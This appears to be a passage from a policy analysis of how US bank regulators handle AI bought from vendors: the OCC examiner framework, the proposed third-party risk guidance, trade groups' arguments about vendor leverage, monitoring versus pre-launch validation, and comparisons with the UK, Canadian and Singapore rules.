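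One component deals specifically with third-party and vendor risk. The OCC groups it with testing and internal audit, as a source of evidence that a bank's controls keep working. Other components also matter to a bank that buys its AI. The table gives three examples from Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary:

| Subject | What a bank may do |
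|---|---|
| Purpose | Document what the system may do, which data it may use and when a person must step in, both before launch and after a material change |
| Model risk | Adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast the model changes, how much its answers vary and how far the bank relies on third-party or continuously updated models |
| Resilience | For more consequential uses, document and test how to detect a failure, suspend the system, fall back on something else and recover |

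The word "adapt" in the row on model risk could justify opposite policies. One bank might test a continuously updated model every week, while another might conclude that it can't validate a model that keeps changing and so do less testing. The OCC similarly suggests that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. An examiner who reads "adapt" as a reason for more testing could ask whether the bank uses a pinned version and how soon it retests after the vendor changes the model.

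The row on resilience brings back something like SR 11-7's contingency plan, at least as a topic for examiners to raise. The OCC also mentions outside agents that deal with the bank through the bank's own channels. For example, a customer's personal AI agent might move money between accounts, which would expose the bank to risks from a vendor's AI that the bank never bought.

The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI. Banks will probably read it anyway because, as Morrison Foerster notes, it indicates what examiners may consider. A bank that prepares answers for examiners will do much of what formal guidance would have required, but it won't know which answers are good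 enough. The framework also binds no one outside the OCC, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC supervise many banks that are not national banks.

### The proposal on third-party relationships

Banks also follow separate guidance on vendors of every kind. The three agencies issued the current version in 2023. On September 11, 2026, they and the National Credit Union Administration proposed a less detailed replacement. Like the current version, it would be non-binding. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the four regulators extended the comment deadline from November 16 to December 16.

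Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the main proposed changes to the 2023 guidance. The proposal omits the earlier lists of factors to consider when a bank negotiates a contract or monitors a vendor. Banks would no longer need an inventory of all their third-party relationships. Examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. If a new technology company cannot share some information, the bank could decide that other factors make up for the missing information. The bank would still be responsible for what its vendors do in regulated activities.

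The 2023 guidance calls for more rigorous oversight of "critical activities", including those with a significant impact on customers. The proposal would also drop this category and focus on "higher-risk" relationships, meaning those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or has a material likelihood of causing material harm to the bank's finances.

This definition fits some vendors much better than AI vendors. If the company that runs a bank's payments goes offline for two days, the disruption is obvious. A foundation model that starts to misread loan applications keeps running, so its failure wouldn't look like a disruption. If it wrongly rejected 5,000 applicants at a bank that earns billions of dollars a year, the errors would barely affect the bank's finances. Unless they amounted to illegal discrimination or broke another rule, the relationship might not count as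 higher-risk. Under the 2023 wording, the effect on customers alone could have made the relationship critical. The agencies could fix this by adding faulty output to the definition, alongside disruption.

### Banks' case that they cannot bargain

Banks disagree with the agencies about vague guidance. In May 2026, four trade groups published *Third Party Risk Management* (Consumer Bankers Association, 2026), based partly on a private meeting of banks, technology companies, and current and former regulators. JPMorgan Chase, Capital One and Anthropic took part, though participation did not imply agreement with the report.

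Their main complaint is that banks, especially small and mid-sized ones, lack the bargaining power to get information from dominant vendors. Nearly all banks rely on a handful of cloud companies and AI developers. A bank "cannot credibly threaten" to leave, the groups argue, so the vendor can refuse to supply test results, performance data or a list of its subcontractors. Detailed guidance helps because a bank can point to the relevant passage and say its supervisor expects an answer. One participant cited the exclusion of generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 as the kind of change that could weaken banks' position.

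The groups' evidence has weaknesses. Their meeting's rules prevent anyone from attributing remarks, and the report doesn't count refusals or name an example. The groups also represent banks, which would benefit from lighter examination. But regulators have reported similar trouble with other vendors. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) describes their finding that core service providers, which run banks' basic systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks.

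The argument is also stronger for cloud computing than for AI models. Moving a bank's systems to another cloud can take years, but switching the model behind a letter-sorting tool mostly takes retesting and new prompts. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, companies outside the top three received more than half of firms' mentions of model vendors. Some vendors disclose far more than others, so a bank that wants documents can choose a more open vendor, though it may have to accept a less capable model.

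### What the trade groups want instead

The groups ask supervisors not to criticise banks for lacking information that no one can buy. This is fair to an individual bank, but it could weaken all banks, because a vendor knows it can safely refuse a request if the bank suffers no consequence for accepting the refusal. The groups' other proposals would limit this danger. They want supervisors to collect reports of vendors that refuse reasonable requests, and to signal that they are willing to examine those vendors directly.

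Supervisors may already be able to examine AI vendors under the Bank Service Company Act, which covers companies that provide services to banks. The groups do not recommend using this power immediately, because it is unclear which vendors the law covers and examiners are scarce. But they note that only a handful of cloud companies and model vendors are relevant, while more than 4,000 banking organisations have to question their vendors separately. Even the prospect of an examination might persuade vendors to provide information. In Colorado, a vendor supplied missing information soon after the insurance regulator drafted a bulletin against it.

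A shared questionnaire would save vendors time. Suppose 1,000 banks each send the same vendor a questionnaire every year, and each takes its staff 20 hours to answer. The vendor spends 20,000 hours a year on them, the work of about ten people. With one shared questionnaire and two hours of specific questions from each bank, it would spend 2,020 hours, the work of about one person. The FDIC is pursuing a related idea, a standards body that would help certify whether vendors meet guidelines on third-party risk, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Such a body, like the voluntary registry that insurance regulators are drafting, could spread the cost of basic checks, but certification can't establish that a model suits a particular bank's borrowers.

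The groups want a bank's responsibility to extend only to the companies it has contracts with. If a bank buys a lending tool from a small company that runs it on a foundation model, the bank would check how well the small company manages its suppliers but would not examine the foundation model's vendor. The bank can hardly demand documents from a vendor it has no contract with, but it can test the finished tool on its own past loans without anyone's permission. Its contract can also require the small company to pass on any notice of a model change.

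### Testing beforehand or stopping the damage

More radically, the report argues that validation before launch no longer works well as the main safeguard, because vendors update AI models too often. The groups would put more weight on continuous monitoring and "circuit breakers", the controls that let a bank detect a failing system, switch it off and use something else. They would prefer good monitoring and a tested plan to extensive documentation without a plan.

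For some tasks they are right. Suppose an AI system handles 2,000 customer disputes a day, and an update after launch raises its error rate from 1% to 4%, adding 60 errors a day. Tests before launch could not have caught this fault, because the update introduced it. If the bank notices within two days, there are 120 extra errors. If it finds out at a review 90 days later, there are 5,400.

Lending is different, because a bad loan may take months to show up as a missed payment. If an update makes the model approve borrowers it should have rejected, the bank could make thousands of such loans before its monitoring shows any losses, and switching off the system won't get the money back. The bank would do better to test the new version on old applications with known outcomes before using it to approve loans. Monitoring can replace some validation only where errors appear quickly. The groups concede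 that tools for real-time monitoring are still at an early stage.

### Whether banks still have guidance on AI

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, supports the exclusion. It argues that SR 11-7 did not fit language models and that applying it rigidly was creating uncertainty and slowing careful use of them. But it faults regulators for not replacing the framework, because examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and challenges its generative AI, and the bank will have to guess what would satisfy them.

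The article also questions whether the label "guidance" offers much protection. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress overturn agencies' rules. SR 26-2 disclaims enforcement more strongly than its predecessor, SR 11-7, so the two aren't exactly comparable. But a bank that depends on its examiner's good opinion may still treat the new guidance as mandatory.

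Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The OCC's framework, released six weeks later, partly supports this view, since it builds on existing practices and does not treat AI as a separate kind of risk.

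Experienced examiners and large banks can probably manage this way, because they know SR 11-7 well and can apply its useful parts to a foundation model. A small bank buying its first AI system would gain more from a few plain instructions that it could also show its vendor, such as to test the system on the bank's own cases, record the version and keep a fallback.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

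Three other regulators include generative AI in their rules or proposals for model risk. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines specifically on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until January 31, 2026.

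| | United States, SR 26-2 | Britain, SS1/23 | Canada, E-23 | Singapore, proposed guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | April 17, 2026 | May 17, 2024 | May 1, 2027 | A 12-month transition after the final version |
| Firms | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with approval to use internal models for capital | Federally regulated banks and insurers | All financial institutions |
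| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Included | Included, along with AI agents |

Under Britain's SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative as well as quantitative, so a system that sorts letters or summarises complaints can count as a model. A bank should satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, validate its own use of the model and monitor the model using the bank's own outcomes. These expectations are close to those in SR 11-7. A senior manager must also take overall responsibility for the bank's management of model risk. The main gap is that SS1/23 does not cover many smaller British banks, because they calculate their capital with standard formulas.

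Canada's Guideline E-23, issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will apply to banks and insurers of all sizes, with the amount of work depending on the risk. OSFI explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and expects firms to bring models from outside suppliers into the same framework as their own. An insurer that buys both a hurricane model and a foundation model will be able to use one set of procedures for both. OSFI gave firms about 20 months to prepare, and some foundation models are on the market for less time than that.

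The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) offers the most practical advice on vendors that disclose little. In December 2024 it described what banks there did when they could not get enough information about third-party AI. They ran extra tests themselves, strengthened their contingency plans and updated contracts to include performance guarantees and audit rights. Some contracts also required the vendor to tell the bank when it added AI to an existing product. Without such a clause, a bank could be using a foundation model that it had neither chosen nor tested.
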